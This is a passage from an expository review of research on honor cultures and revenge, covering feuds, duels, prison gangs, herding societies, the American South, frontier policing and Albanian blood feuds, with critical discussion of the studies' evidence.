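Groups also punish their own members to keep the peace with outsiders. The political scientists James Fearon and David Laitin modeled this in 1996, and papers by Thrasher and Handfield and by Fouka and Schläpfer draw on their work. The model has two kinds of peaceful equilibrium. In one, people avoid quarrels with members of the other group because they expect any quarrel to spread. In the other, the victim's group doesn't retaliate, because it expects the offender's group to find and punish him.

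Fear of a wider conflict can deter offenders even when groups have very little information, since the victim's group can retaliate against anyone on the other side. But a single accident or misunderstanding can then start that conflict. When each group punishes its own offenders, this also breaks the cycle of revenge. If group B kills a murderer from group A, A has a death to avenge, but if A punishes him itself, nobody has to take revenge because no outsider has injured A.

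A group has little reason to punish a useful member unless his conduct hurts the other members. Collective responsibility provides that reason, because outsiders hold the whole group liable for what any member does. Thrasher and Handfield note that medieval merchants used a similar system. Ergaver writes that in Montenegro and Albania, the head of a household was liable for its members' behavior toward the rest of the clan or village and had the right to punish those members.

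### Prison gangs

Thrasher and Handfield cite the economist David Skarbek's research on American prison gangs, which have detailed rules about who may use violence, against whom and when. A gang is responsible for its members' actions, so a member who stabs someone over a private grudge puts all the others at risk. Members therefore need the gang's permission to fight, and one who fights without it can be as much of a liability as a coward.

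Skarbek attributes the rise of these gangs to the huge growth of the prison population. When prisons were small and inmates met repeatedly, they could learn how each other behaved. In a large prison, it is easier to know an inmate's gang than his history, so the gang's reputation replaces his own, and the gang can guarantee that he will pay his debts. However, the same arrangement could draw a whole gang into a fight that its leaders failed to prevent.

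### Duels

The economists Douglas Allen and Clyde Reed argue in a 2006 article that duels were a way to find out whom to trust in politics. Thrasher and Handfield prefer this explanation to revenge, even though duels usually began with an insult, because the European aristocrats who fought most duels had fairly secure property rights and less need to deter thieves.

When elites fought duels, officials often owed their positions to patronage, so a man with strong social connections could expect to gain more from staying in good standing than an outsider trying to join the elite. Suppose good standing is worth 100 to the connected man and 20 to the outsider, and the danger of a duel is equivalent to a loss of 50. The connected man will accept a challenge and the outsider will decline, which shows the elite that the outsider doesn't belong.

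If duels were meant to show who was willing to take the risk, that would explain why duelists used inaccurate pistols and fought over trivial insults. Something close to a lottery was enough for that purpose, though it would have been a poor test of fighting skill. Allen and Reed also point out that dueling declined when officials began to be appointed on merit.

Not every duelist made this calculation. Handfield and Thrasher discuss the Duke of Wellington, who fought a duel even though he was a poor shot, his church condemned dueling, and his death would have harmed the political causes he cared about. Like the father in Arizona, he seems to have treated the norm as binding regardless of what he would gain.

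A duel confines a quarrel to two people and a single meeting, with witnesses to check that both follow the rules. Neither family then has to attack the other to prove its courage.

### Paying for blood in Montenegro

Families can also end a feud by paying compensation. Montenegro is one of the best-documented examples, partly because the anthropologist Boehm studied its feuds in the field and in archives in the 1960s. Otterbein, also an anthropologist, describes the society in Boehm's account as made up of households, clans and tribes. Its people had a custom of blood revenge and a customary way of making peace, called *umir*. Stanimirović and Divac argue in *Blood Feuds in Serbia, Montenegro, and Albania Over the Past Two Centuries* (2025) that the culture of honor shaped both.

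Ergaver describes a 1440 settlement after a killing between two clans of the Paštrovići, a community on the Adriatic coast. Each clan chose twelve arbiters, and the twenty-four men jointly decided how much compensation to require for the dead man. The clans confirmed the treaty in May, less than two months after meeting to make peace. They agreed to become godparents to each other's children, and both were financially liable if they broke the treaty. They met before the Venetian authorities in the town of Kotor, who acted only as witnesses and had no say in the amount of compensation.

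Other treaties from the area specified the penalty for breaking the peace. It was 200 gold ducats in 1431, 100 Serbian perpers (about 50 ducats) in 1437 and 500 silver denari (about 21 ducats) in 1438, at the exchange rates Ergaver gives. The parties evidently thought someone might break the peace and wanted the whole community to have a reason to prevent it.

Money alone might not have been enough, since a family that accepted payment for a dead relative could look afraid to fight. The ceremony may have helped. In a survey in the 1870s, the legal scholar Valtazar Bogišić asked people in Montenegro, Herzegovina and Albania whether making peace involved any humiliation. In three answers, respondents denied this and said that only honorable people took part. But Darovec (2017), in *Blood Feud as Gift Exchange*, finds that other answers describe acts of humiliation and penance as necessary to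 the settlement. An apology can therefore restore the standing of the victim's family without a killing, at least when it is public and humbling enough.

These ways of limiting revenge need different kinds of information, and different kinds of power over members.

| Method | Information needed | Power needed |
|---|---|---|
| Groups punish their own offenders | Victims must know the offender's group, and his group must be able to identify him | The group must be able to punish or expel him |
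| Gangs authorize violence | Other prisoners must know who belongs to which gang, and leaders must know who started a fight | Leaders must be able to punish members who fight without permission |
| Duels | Members of the elite must hear who accepted a challenge and who refused | They must be able to exclude those who refused from positions and favors |
| Compensation | Both sides must agree on who suffered what harm, and on a price | Leaders must be able to collect the payment and restrain relatives who still want revenge |

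None of these methods requires a police force, but they all work better when members find it hard to leave. Expulsion, for example, is a weak threat to someone who can easily join another clan or gang.

### When two groups judge people differently

These arrangements also rely on the two sides having similar ideas about what makes someone respectable. Fouka and Schläpfer model what happens when those ideas differ. In one kind of group, people keep track of who punishes those who wrong them, while in the other they keep track of who cooperates and avoid those who don't. Either kind of reputation can sustain cooperation within a group.

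For example, a herder from the first kind of group might meet a farmer from the second and have the chance to repair a well together. Each can contribute or not. Contributing takes 1 unit of effort and produces benefits worth 1.5, which the two share equally. If both contribute, each gains 0.5. But each would do better by leaving the work to the other, since he gets back only 0.75 for the 1 unit he puts in. Afterward, either can punish the other, which does 0.5 units of damage but also leaves the punisher worse off.

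A herder who meets a tough herder contributes, because he would save only 0.25 by refusing and would then lose 0.5 when the other punished him. A farmer who meets a farmer with a good reputation could also save 0.25 by refusing, but he contributes because other farmers would hear about a refusal and stop working with him.

When the herder meets the farmer, the herder contributes nothing because neither of these reasons applies to him. Punishing is costly and wins no respect among farmers, so the farmer won't punish him. Other herders don't care whether he contributed.

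If the farmer contributes, he loses 0.25 while the herder gains 0.75. If he refuses, the herder may punish him to look tough to other herders, even though the herder contributed nothing himself. The farmer will contribute only if he thinks the chance of punishment is above 50 percent. If he can choose his partners, he will avoid herders altogether. To the farmer, the herder looks like a cheat and a bully, although the herder has done nothing that would damage his reputation at home.

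In this case, the two groups cooperate with each other half as often as two groups that both judge people by whether they punish would. Sharing gossip doesn't solve the problem, because even if the herder learns that the farmer is honest, he still has nothing to gain by treating him well.

The result depends on each group keeping only one kind of record. Many honor cultures also expect people to be honest and hospitable, and Hernandez and colleagues' Strong Reciprocators both cooperate and punish. If other herders thought less of a man who cheated strangers, the conflict might disappear. The farmers in the model also have no court or police to punish the herder for them.

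### Evidence from folklore

Nobody has directly measured which kind of reputation matters in each society, so Fouka and Schläpfer used a catalog of folklore to calculate the share of each society's traditional story elements that concern revenge, retaliation or punishment. This measure is rough because a story in which a king or god punishes a thief may count as much as one about a feud.

Fouka and Schläpfer examined nearly 24,000 children of immigrants in surveys from 32 European countries between 2002 and 2016. Respondents were more likely to say they belonged to a group that suffered discrimination if the folklore of their parents' country and their country of residence differed more in how often revenge appeared. The comparison controlled for general differences between countries of origin and between countries of residence. For example, Fouka and Schläpfer estimate that someone of Egyptian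 origin is about 4 percentage points more likely to report discrimination in Britain than in Greece, where revenge stories are almost as common as in Egypt.

The pattern ran mainly in the direction the model predicts. People reported more discrimination when revenge was more common in the folklore of their parents' country than in that of their new one, but not when it was less common. Differences in how often folklore featured violence or cheating didn't have the same effect, so the result probably isn't explained just by immigrants coming from violent or dishonest places. Still, feeling discriminated against is only an indirect sign that other people avoid you. In a smaller sample, where Fouka and Schläpfer included two other measures of attitudes to revenge, the folklore measure no longer had a significant effect, although a measure based on anthropologists' descriptions did.

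Their second test concerned armed conflicts in Africa and Asia between the ethnic group that controlled the government and groups excluded from power. Conflict was more likely when the two groups differed more in how often their folklore featured revenge. It was least likely when revenge was common in the folklore of both, which suggests that two vengeful groups may deter each other.

But the size of this effect is very uncertain. In the simplest analysis, a difference one standard deviation larger was associated with about 0.25 standard deviations more conflict, which was only marginally significant. With more controls, the estimate rose to about 1.1. In a subsample of 550 observations, with a further control for how the groups organized kinship, it rose to 37 in one version and 354 in another. Effects that large aren't believable, and suggest the data contain too few comparable pairs of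 groups to separate revenge from other cultural differences. The study also counted only conflicts that killed at least 25 people, and a civil war on that scale has many causes besides a disagreement about how to earn respect.

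## Does the record of herding societies support the models?

Herding is the standard example of the conditions in which the models predict retaliation. Richard Nisbett and Dov Cohen set out the argument most fully in their 1996 book *Culture of Honor*. Herds are easier to steal than crops because a thief can drive the animals away. Herders also need a lot of pasture, so they tend to live far apart and far from any court, which makes a reputation for retaliation especially useful to them. In the University of Michigan's *English cavaliers responsible for Southern predisposition to violence*, Nisbett adds that herders use public quarrels to show that they are tough.

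Linquist points out that this hypothesis contains two claims. The first is that herding produces honor norms, and the second is that people who grow up with those norms react more violently to insults. Evidence from a society could easily confirm one claim and not the other, and the best-known experiments test only the claim about insults.

### Insulting students in Michigan

Cohen and colleagues ran three experiments on white male students from the South and the North at the University of Michigan. Each student had to take a questionnaire down a narrow hallway. On the way, an accomplice of the researchers bumped into some of them and called each one an "asshole". The others made the same trip without being insulted.

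In the first experiment, 83 students finished a story in which a man sees a rival trying to kiss his fiancée. In the second, the researchers measured hormones in the saliva of 173 students. In the third, which involved 148 students, a 6-foot-3, 250-pound man walked straight toward each student in a hallway with room for only one of them.

| Result | Southerners, insulted | Southerners, not insulted | Northerners, insulted | Northerners, not insulted |
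|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ended the story with violence or a threat | 75% | 20% | 41% | 55% |
| Rise in cortisol, a stress hormone | 79% | 42% | 33% | 39% |
| Rise in testosterone | 12% | 4% | 6% | 4% |
| Distance at which the student gave way | 37 inches | 108 inches | 59 inches | 75 inches |

The insult had a large effect on southerners but little effect on northerners. Southerners who hadn't been insulted gave way earliest, which fits the courtesy that Leung and Cohen found alongside approval of violence.

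Southerners also thought the insult had damaged their reputation. If another student had apparently seen it, they guessed he considered them less manly, although they didn't rate themselves as less manly. We should expect this if honor depends on what other people believe.

However, an insult that nobody saw made southerners about as aggressive as one with witnesses. In the deterrence models, a fight that nobody hears about has no benefit. Cohen and colleagues suggest that the witnesses mattered little because they were strangers the student would never meet again. That may be right, but the result also fits Robert Frank's idea that people retaliate because they are angry, whether or not it helps their reputation.

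Some other measures showed no effect. Insulted southerners didn't see more hostility in neutral pictures, accept stronger electric shocks to look tough, or boast more on questionnaires about drinking and fast driving. In the first experiment, 85 percent of insulted southerners looked at least as angry as amused, compared with 35 percent of northerners, but this difference didn't clearly reappear in the later experiments. Cohen and colleagues attribute this to the gum students had in their mouths to collect saliva, which kept them from talking. With this many measures and fairly small groups, one or two of the positive results could be due to chance.

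The experiments are good evidence that some southerners in the 1990s still reacted to insults as an honor culture would lead them to, but they do little to explain why. The students came from well-off families, with median incomes between $80,000 and $100,000 in the third experiment, and presumably few of them had ever had to protect livestock. If herding did produce the norms, they had persisted among people who no longer herded. But the students would behave the same way if the norms came from slavery or poverty, which historians have also used to explain southern violence.

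### Herders' descendants around the world

Testing the claim about origins requires comparing many societies that relied on herding to different degrees. *Herding, Armed Conflict, and a Culture of Honor* (Cao, Enke and colleagues, 2025) makes the largest such comparison. The study first circulated in 2021, and Enke's website lists it as conditionally accepted by the *American Economic Review*.

Cao and colleagues used the Ethnographic Atlas, a database of how ethnic groups lived before industrialization. For 1,127 groups, they estimated the share of subsistence that came from animals that need open pasture, such as cattle, sheep and camels. The share averaged 14 percent and exceeded half in only about one group in twenty. They then matched these groups to the languages people speak today, so that a Portuguese speaker in Brazil counts as a descendant of the Portuguese.

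Their main conflict data cover events between 1989 and 2016 in which an organized group used armed force and killed at least one person. They compared about 7,000 language groups, each only with others in the same country. Groups whose ancestors had relied more on herding had more conflict in their territory. The relationship was clear but modest, with one standard deviation more herding associated with about a tenth of a standard deviation more conflict, or roughly 0.13 extra events per group over the whole period.

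The other evidence points the same way, and most of the effects are similarly small.

| Evidence | Sample | Effect of one standard deviation more herding |
|---|---|---|
| Armed conflict worldwide | About 7,000 language groups | 0.09 to 0.11 standard deviations more conflict |
| Armed conflict in Africa | About 2,200 language groups | 0.11 to 0.14 more |
| Willingness to punish and take revenge | About 74,000 people in 75 countries | 0.07 more |
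| Violence and revenge in folklore | About 1,100 societies | 0.12 to 0.17 more |
| Traditional acceptance of violence | 60 societies | 0.13 to 0.26 more |

The survey asked people how willing they were to punish someone who treated them unfairly, to punish someone who treated others unfairly, and to take revenge, even if doing so left them worse off. Such willingness is very close to the definition of an honor culture. But of the three measures, willingness to take revenge had the weakest relationship with herding, and that relationship was only marginally significant. Herders' descendants were about as willing to punish unfairness to others as unfairness to themselves, so they may resemble Hernandez and colleagues' Strong Reciprocators more than men who care only about their own standing.

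In the small sample of 60 societies, herding societies were more accepting of violence against other societies and against members of their own society outside the local community. They showed no clear difference in their acceptance of violence within the local community. This supports Moritz's view that herders mostly need to defend themselves against outsiders, but it fits poorly with the usual picture of a man fighting his neighbor over an insult.

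### Retaliation without much deterrence

The study's findings on timing are the most useful for testing the models. Groups with more herding ancestry had considerably more conflict than others after a year with conflict, but were no more likely to have a conflict after a year of peace. When Cao and colleagues looked at ten-day periods, the effect was largest immediately after a conflict and had almost disappeared about forty days later. They cite ethnographic research suggesting that herders retaliate quickly so that the enemy knows what the attack is for.

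Cao and colleagues argue that this fits deterrence. Deterrence should make attacks on herders rare, but when somebody makes a mistake or acts recklessly, retaliation continues the conflict.

This explains why herders can be vengeful without starting more conflicts, but the evidence for deterrence is weak. If a reputation for revenge kept attackers away, we might expect herding groups to have fewer initial conflicts than other groups, but they had about the same number. Perhaps herds tempt more attackers and the reputation for revenge deters the extra ones. To find out, researchers would need to know how often people were tempted to attack but decided not to.

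The conflicts in the data also may not involve the people the models describe. Cao and colleagues know where each conflict took place and which language people there speak, but this doesn't show that those people did the fighting. A battle between an army and a rebel group from elsewhere would still count toward the local group's total.

To check whether revenge was involved, the researchers searched nearly 130,000 descriptions of conflict events in Africa for words related to revenge, punishment and retaliation, and found such words in 1,973 of them, or about 1.5 percent. Ancestral herding strongly predicted whether a group had experienced at least one such event, but not whether it had experienced only other kinds of conflict.

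This comparison is less decisive than it seems, because a group with more conflicts has more chances for at least one description to mention revenge. If each description has a 1.5 percent chance of mentioning revenge, the chance of at least one mention is about 14 percent for a group with ten events and about 78 percent for a group with a hundred. More conflict of any kind could therefore produce much of the pattern. A separate test avoids this problem by comparing individual events. Descriptions that mentioned herding were more likely to mention revenge, even after the researchers accounted for the description's length. But that test covers people who herd today, not the descendants of herders.

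### Do herding regions differ in other ways?

Herding regions are often dry, remote and poor, any of which might encourage violence. Cao and colleagues therefore control for population density, ethnic divisions, rugged terrain, historical political organization and the brightness of lights at night, a rough measure of economic development. They also compare groups within the same country, so differences between national governments can't explain the results. Adding controls for climate, religion, distance from the capital and whether the government excludes the group from power hardly changes the effect of herding.

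They then estimate that unmeasured differences would have to matter more than four times as much as the measured ones to account for the whole relationship with conflict. This is reassuring if the unmeasured differences are broadly similar to the measured ones, which no calculation can establish.

An alternative explanation is seasonal migration. If the rains fail, migrating herders may arrive on farmland before the harvest, and their animals trample the crops. Such conflicts would have more to do with land than with honor. But Cao and colleagues found the relationship both in and out of the growing season. It also held for herders who don't migrate, though less clearly in the worldwide data on conflicts involving the government.

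They argue that another explanation would have to be correlated with herding, have no effect after a peaceful year, prolong conflicts once they began, and mainly affect conflicts involving revenge. I find this persuasive against some rival explanations, such as a general taste for violence, but less so against a weak local state. Where police and soldiers rarely go, a conflict may last longer simply because nobody stops it, and the victims may have no way to respond except revenge.

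Nisbett and Cohen's hypothesis depends on weak law as well as on herding. Cao and colleagues measured how much people's ancestors relied on herds, but not how far they lived from a court or how often thieves took their animals. The study can therefore test whether herding is associated with revenge, but not whether theft and weak enforcement explain the association.

### Homicide in the American South

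Nisbett's earlier evidence came from homicides. Cohen and colleagues report that white men in the South had higher homicide rates than white men in the North, but only for homicides that arose from arguments, not for killings during a robbery or burglary. This pattern fits an honor culture better than a general tendency toward crime.

Nisbett and Andrew Reaves linked homicide within the rural South to herding. Chu, Loftin and Rivera (2000) reexamined and challenged that link in *Herding and Homicide*. Killings are rare in rural counties, which makes them hard to compare. In a county with 5,000 white men, a single homicide in a year raises the rate from 0 to 20 per 100,000, so a few small counties or unrecorded deaths can determine the result. Land suited to herding may also be poorer than cropland, so researchers have to separate the effect of herding from that of poverty.

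Supporters of the hypothesis can reply that other evidence doesn't depend on those counties. An earlier version of the study by Cao, Enke and colleagues, *Herding, Warfare, and a Culture of Honor* (2022), cites Pauline Grosjean's finding that homicide is more common where herders once settled in the South, but not in the North. A herding background alone is therefore unlikely to cause violence. Comparisons of homicide rates between countries have also given the hypothesis little support. The link between herding and revenge looks stronger in data on armed conflict than in data on murder, which is surprising for a theory that began as an explanation of quarrels between individuals.

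### Learned, inherited or evolved?

Even if herding does lead to honor norms, it could do so in several ways. Linquist compares four evolutionary models and argues that most of the available evidence fits all of them. For example, the usual comparison between northerners and southerners can't show whether ancestry, upbringing or historical conditions are responsible, because the two groups differ in all three.

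The accounts predict different outcomes when herders take up farming. The table covers three accounts that Linquist discusses and the simpler possibility that people learn from their own experience.

| Why herders retaliate | What should happen when they become farmers |
|---|---|
| Harsh conditions trigger an evolved disposition | Retaliation fades fairly soon |
| Individuals learn that yielding invites theft | It fades as people learn that yielding is now safe |
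| They inherit norms that spread because they helped earlier herders | It fades slowly, perhaps over generations |
| They inherit norms that spread whether or not they helped anyone | It may last indefinitely |

If norms spread regardless of their benefits, honor norms also shouldn't be consistently more common among herders. Cao and colleagues' results, especially those on folklore, are evidence against this account of how honor cultures begin. It could still explain how they last, and Linquist distinguishes between the two questions.

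The evidence that honor norms persist counts against the idea that people respond only to their present circumstances. The Michigan students no longer lived under whatever conditions produced southern honor norms. Cao and colleagues found that ancestral herding still predicted conflict after they controlled for how much of a group's land is used for herding today. But Anderson's code of the streets developed in a city with no herds, which suggests that distrust of the police can be enough to produce such norms. Conditions may create the norms, and upbringing may then preserve them.

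Linquist analyzed ethnographic records and found aggressive reactions more often in herding societies than in those that lived by small-scale farming. He concludes that the best explanation is cultural niche construction, in which a community's practices change the conditions its members face. An honor culture fits this description well because the norm of retaliation makes it more dangerous not to retaliate.

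Linquist singles out Robert Edgerton's fieldwork in East Africa as evidence that herding itself matters. Edgerton studied four peoples, the Hehe, Kamba, Pokot and Sebei. Each had both herding and farming communities, so he could compare people who shared much of their culture but made their living differently. Herders from different peoples resembled each other and differed from the farmers on many questions about values and personality.

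This is a much better comparison than the one between North and South, but there were only four pairs. If chance decided which community in each pair was more aggressive, there would be a one-in-sixteen probability of it being the herders in every pair. People who disliked open conflict may also have preferred to live in the farming villages.

Edgerton's teacher, Walter Goldschmidt, had another explanation for the difference. Farmers can't easily move away, and they need their neighbors' help with harvests and defense, so they learn to hide their anger. Herders depend less on the people around them, so they can quarrel more openly. If he is right, herding would go with aggression even without theft.

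Better evidence would come from comparing herders who face different amounts of theft, or who live at different distances from a working court. Researchers could also follow herding families who take up farming and see whether their children and grandchildren still retaliate. Studying children born to herders but raised by farming families would help separate genetic dispositions from upbringing, though such cases are probably too rare for a large study.

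### Do avengers have more children?

In evolutionary models, retaliation also has to benefit the people who practice it, at least while it is spreading. The best-known evidence comes from two Amazonian peoples who lived by hunting and gardening, so it bears on revenge where there are no police but not on the defense of herds.

In 1988, the anthropologist Napoleon Chagnon published data on the Yanomamö, who often raided other villages to avenge a killing. A man who had taken part in a killing went through a purification ritual and became known as an *unokai*. About 44 percent of men aged 25 or over were unokai. Unokai had an average of 4.9 children, compared with 1.6 for other men.

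Much of this threefold difference is due to age, since older men have had more time both to kill and to have children.

| Age | Unokai: number of men | Unokai: average children | Others: number of men | Others: average children |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20–24 | 5 | 1.0 | 78 | 0.2 |
| 25–30 | 14 | 1.6 | 58 | 0.9 |
| 31–40 | 43 | 2.8 | 61 | 2.0 |
| Over 40 | 75 | 7.0 | 46 | 4.2 |

If the other men had been as old as the unokai, they would have averaged about 3.0 children by these figures. The unokai would still have had about 60 percent more, which is a large advantage for natural selection to act on. But killing may not have caused that advantage. The anthropologist Brian Ferguson objected that village headmen tend to have more wives and are also likely to be unokai, so being a headman could explain both the killing and the extra children.

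Chagnon's comparison also left out men who had already died. Suppose ten men take revenge, three die young without children, and the other seven have five children each. The survivors average 5 children, but all ten men average 3.5, which is the relevant figure for someone deciding whether to take revenge.

In 2009, Stephen Beckerman and colleagues reported the opposite result for the Waorani of Ecuador, who may have had the highest homicide rate of any society anthropologists have studied. The researchers interviewed 121 elders and reconstructed the raiding histories of 95 warriors. The more aggressive warriors didn't have more wives or children than milder ones, and fewer of their children survived to adulthood.

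Beckerman and colleagues suggest the timing of raids may explain the difference. The Yanomamö had long peaceful intervals between rounds of revenge, during which a successful warrior could marry and raise children. Among the Waorani, revenge followed more quickly, and raiders often killed women and children too. This fits the break-even condition, since revenge that soon brings another raid gives the avenger little time in peace. The explanation is plausible, but two societies are too few to test it, and the studies measured aggression differently.

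Neither study directly measures a man's reputation for retaliating, which is central to the deterrence models. A man whose reputation keeps everyone away may never have to kill, so he would count as peaceful. A better test would compare men whose neighbors expected them to retaliate with men whose neighbors did not.

The models also do not always predict that avengers will do better. In the hawk–dove game, hawks spread only until they do no better than doves, and then both remain. A researcher who studied the population at that point would find that aggressive individuals had as many offspring as peaceful ones, even though aggression had once been an advantage.

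## Do honor norms fade when courts and police arrive?

The models suggest that if people respond mainly to their own risks, retaliation should fall sharply once authorities become reliable enough, as it did at about 50 percent effectiveness in Nowak and colleagues' simulation. But if anyone who stops looking tough becomes the easiest target, as in de Courson and colleagues' model, a neighborhood can stay violent long after the police arrive. Parents who keep teaching their children to hit back would further delay the decline in violence.

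The ideal test would give similar people reliable law at different times. The North American frontier comes fairly close, because settlers there sometimes arrived before the law and sometimes after it. But people choose where to settle, and if violent men prefer places without sheriffs, those places will be violent even if sheriffs make no difference.

### Hockey players from beyond the forts

The psychologist Steven Pinker has suggested that western Canada was more peaceful than the American West because its federal police, the Mounties, arrived before most settlers. In *Canada's History of Violence* (The New York Times, 2015), the economist Pascual Restrepo summarized the results of his test of this idea in Alberta, Saskatchewan and Manitoba. He compared communities near the early Mountie forts with communities at least 62 miles (100 kilometers) from them when settlers arrived around 1900.

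No homicide statistics exist for that period, so Restrepo used the 1911 census. Remote settlements had more widows than widowers, which suggests unusually many men were dying there. He suspects homicide, but dangerous work could also explain it. More direct evidence comes from 2014, when the communities that had been far from a fort had 45 percent more homicides per person and 55 percent more violent crime, after he accounted for population and urbanization.

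The police chose the sites of the first forts mostly to control the whiskey trade and First Nations hunting grounds, so their choice didn't depend on how violent later farmers would be. But a community that was far from a fort in 1900 may still be remote today, with fewer jobs and a longer drive to a hospital.

Restrepo therefore looked at people who had left, analyzing 737 hockey players from the prairies who played in the National Hockey League between 1980 and 2007. Players from places beyond the Mounties' reach spent about 1.4 minutes per game in the penalty box, compared with about 1 minute for the others. The gap remained among players on the same team and in the same position, after accounting for age, experience, height and weight. Since these men faced the same referees, differences in present-day policing can't explain the gap. Recruitment might explain it, if a boy from a remote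 town is more likely to reach the league as a fighter than as a scorer.

The hockey comparison shows that the players brought something with them, but it could be a culture their great-grandparents had before reaching Canada. According to his abstract, which *The Mounties, Hockey Violence, and the Origins of Peace in the Canadian Prairies* (2015) reproduces, Restrepo found that early policing displaced violent cultures that immigrants had brought with them. If so, people from similar backgrounds turned out differently depending on how close the police were.

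It is less clear that law enforcement was the reason. Fanning (2012), in *Forging a Frontier*, argues that the Mounties acted more often as a "social bonding agent" than as police, providing services and helping isolated settlers form permanent communities. A settler near a fort may have had less need to fight both because he could report a thief and because he knew his neighbors.

### Gold before government

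*The Wild West is Wild* (Couttenier, Grosjean and Sangnier, 2017) uses the timing of mineral discoveries to study the same question in the United States. A miner who finds a rich claim before there is a court has to defend it himself, much as a herder has to defend his animals.

Researchers matched more than 17,500 discoveries to historical maps and recorded whether the land already belonged to a colony or to a county within a state. They treated territories as unorganized because law enforcement there was minimal. Of today's 3,108 counties in the contiguous United States, 849 have had discoveries, and 217 had at least one before formal government was established.

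In 2000, counties with more of these early discoveries had more murders and assaults, and the effect was slightly larger for gold and silver. Discoveries made after government arrived had no lasting effect. The early ones hardly affected property or drug crime, which fits a norm of personal violence better than general lawlessness.

The effect is real but small. A one standard deviation increase in early discoveries was associated with an increase in violent crime of about 4 percent of a standard deviation. Couttenier and colleagues point out that income and high school graduation have similar effects, at 5 percent each, but those are also small.

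The comparison by Couttenier and colleagues is less prone than most to bias from settlers choosing where to live, because prospectors rushed wherever they heard of minerals, and discoveries were about as common just before a county got its government as just after. Most of the effect came from discoveries in the last ten years before government, so a short period without law seems to have been enough. But the men who rushed to a camp with no sheriff may have differed from those who came a few years later. Couttenier and colleagues estimate that unmeasured differences would need to matter 1.13 times as much as all the measured ones to remove the effect, which is not a large margin.

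They also studied homicides between 1790 and 1900 in 63 counties with historical records. Counties with early discoveries averaged 24 homicides a year per 100,000 people, compared with 10 in counties where all the discoveries came later and 7 in counties with none. In the first group, the homicide rate almost doubled in years with a new discovery. But this group had only five counties, three of them in California, and the estimated increase was only marginally significant.

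The records also begin only after each county had a government, so they can't show what happened before then. They do show that new finds still led to killings after the law had arrived, which is evidence for a delay, at least where violence came before the law. *Once upon a time in the Wild West*, a summary by Sangnier's institute, the Aix-Marseille School of Economics, accordingly limits the conclusion to institutions that existed before violence became the norm.

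### Scots-Irish settlers in the North and South

Historians most often blame southern honor norms on the Scots-Irish, who also settled in the North. *A History of Violence* (Grosjean 2014) compares what happened to them in the two regions. The Scots-Irish came from the borderlands of England and Scotland by way of Ulster, in the north of Ireland, and more than 200,000 reached America between 1717 and 1775. At first they were violent wherever they settled, and in New England they were more than twice as likely as other colonists to commit murder or be murdered.

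Grosjean used the 1790 census to measure the Scots-Irish share of the population in 147 counties, and compared it with homicide rates from 2000 to 2007. She found no clear relationship in the North. In the Deep South, which in this sample means Virginia and the Carolinas, a Scots-Irish share one percentage point higher was associated with 25 percent more homicides by white offenders, or about one extra killing a year for every 200,000 white residents. The figure was 18 percent when she compared only counties in the same state.

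To test whether institutions explained the difference between regions, she used two measures of how well established local government was. One was the age of the county, since creating a county brought sheriffs, courts and jails. The other was the number of newspapers per person in 1840, since a local press helps hold officials to account. The table shows her estimates of how much homicide changes when the share of Scots-Irish settlers is one percentage point higher.

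| Type of county | All homicides | Homicides by white offenders |
|---|---|---|
| Newest, with the fewest newspapers | 54% more | 80% more |
| Average | 18% more | 15% more |
| Oldest, with the most newspapers | Fewer | Fewer |

The first and last rows describe hypothetical counties at the extremes of the data, so the exact numbers deserve little weight. More importantly, weak institutions predicted homicide only where Scots-Irish settlers were also present. This counts against the simplest version of the deterrence models, in which anyone without a court learns to retaliate.

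Grosjean also examined German settlers, who came at about the same time and for similar reasons, including poverty and religious discrimination, but their numbers didn't predict homicide in the South. The southern killings linked to Scots-Irish settlement were mostly between acquaintances, as we'd expect if men were defending their reputations. Robbery wasn't systematically higher where more Scots-Irish had settled.

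She found little support for herding as the explanation. The number of sheep and hogs per person in 1840 didn't predict violence, even in combination with Scots-Irish settlement, except within the South.

The most violent Scots-Irish families may have chosen the least governed counties. To address this, Grosjean predicted where Scots-Irish families would settle partly from the distance to Shallow Ford, a river crossing on the main wagon road south, and got similar results. But she had no comparable way to predict which counties would have good institutions. A county with an old courthouse and several newspapers may have differed from its neighbors in many other ways, so she advises caution. The southern result is also based on only 39 counties in the Deep South.

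### How long does it take?

In Grosjean's data, the link between Scots-Irish settlement and homicide in the South weakened by roughly 3.4 percent a year between 1980 and 2007. At that rate, it would halve every 20 years, and about 3 percent of it would remain after a century.

The effect can't have faded at a constant rate since the settlers arrived, because it would then have been more than a thousand times as strong in 1790 as in 2007. The fading must have started later or sped up. This fits Grosjean's explanation that southern institutions were weak for much of that time and gradually caught up with northern ones.

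Attitudes also changed. In national surveys, people of Scots-Irish ancestry in the Deep South were about 6 percentage points more likely than others to keep a gun at home, and they had less confidence in the federal government and the Supreme Court. On average, these differences were more than four times as large among people born before 1953 as among those born later.

Restrepo found a similar pattern in hockey, where players' origins mattered less as they gained experience, and much less for those born in the 1980s than for earlier generations. *Canadian Crime Rates in the Penalty Box* (2018), which shows that hockey penalties and violent crime in Canada have risen and fallen together, points to lead as another possible explanation. Lead damages the developing brain, and children born after the mid-1970s were exposed to less of it as the air became cleaner. This could explain why all players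 became less violent, but it would explain the shrinking gap between players only if lead fell faster in places far from the old forts.

Some kinds of violence seem to respond more quickly. Jensen and Ramey (2020), in *Going postal*, found fewer duels in nineteenth-century American states with more federal post offices, their measure of state capacity. This evidence is indirect because post offices don't enforce the law. Allen, Anderson and Diao (2026), in *Native-Settler Violence and Weak Institutions on the American Frontier*, studied killings between settlers and more than 200 tribes, and report that violent deaths stopped when state institutions arrived. But by then many tribes had lost their land or moved to reservations, so the end of the killing doesn't show that both sides had come to trust the courts.

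Honor norms in the US South haven't disappeared. *Observing the Southern US Culture of Honor Using Large-Scale Social Media Analysis* (2024) reports that internet users from regions with a stronger culture of honor are still more likely to show the traits the theory predicts. This evidence fits a gradual decline over several generations better than a sudden collapse or norms that never fade.

### Albania after communism

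If better enforcement weakens honor norms, worse enforcement should revive them. Albania is the usual example. The Kanun, the customary code of its northern highlands, allowed a family to avenge a killing or a serious insult by killing the offender or one of his relatives. The communist government harshly suppressed these feuds for more than four decades, but they returned after it fell in the early 1990s. In 1997, the state briefly lost control of much of the country, soldiers deserted, and about 2,000 people died in the fighting.

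Nobody knows how many people the feuds have killed. Philip Alston, the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, visited in 2010 and reported government figures that fell from 45 killings in 1998 to one in 2009. An Albanian reconciliation group put the total since the fall of communism in the thousands. The police can lower their count by recording a revenge killing as an ordinary murder. Groups that mediate feuds have a reason to emphasize the problem, and people seeking asylum have a reason to claim they are in one. Counting only killings also leaves out much of the harm, since men who expect revenge may stay indoors for years.

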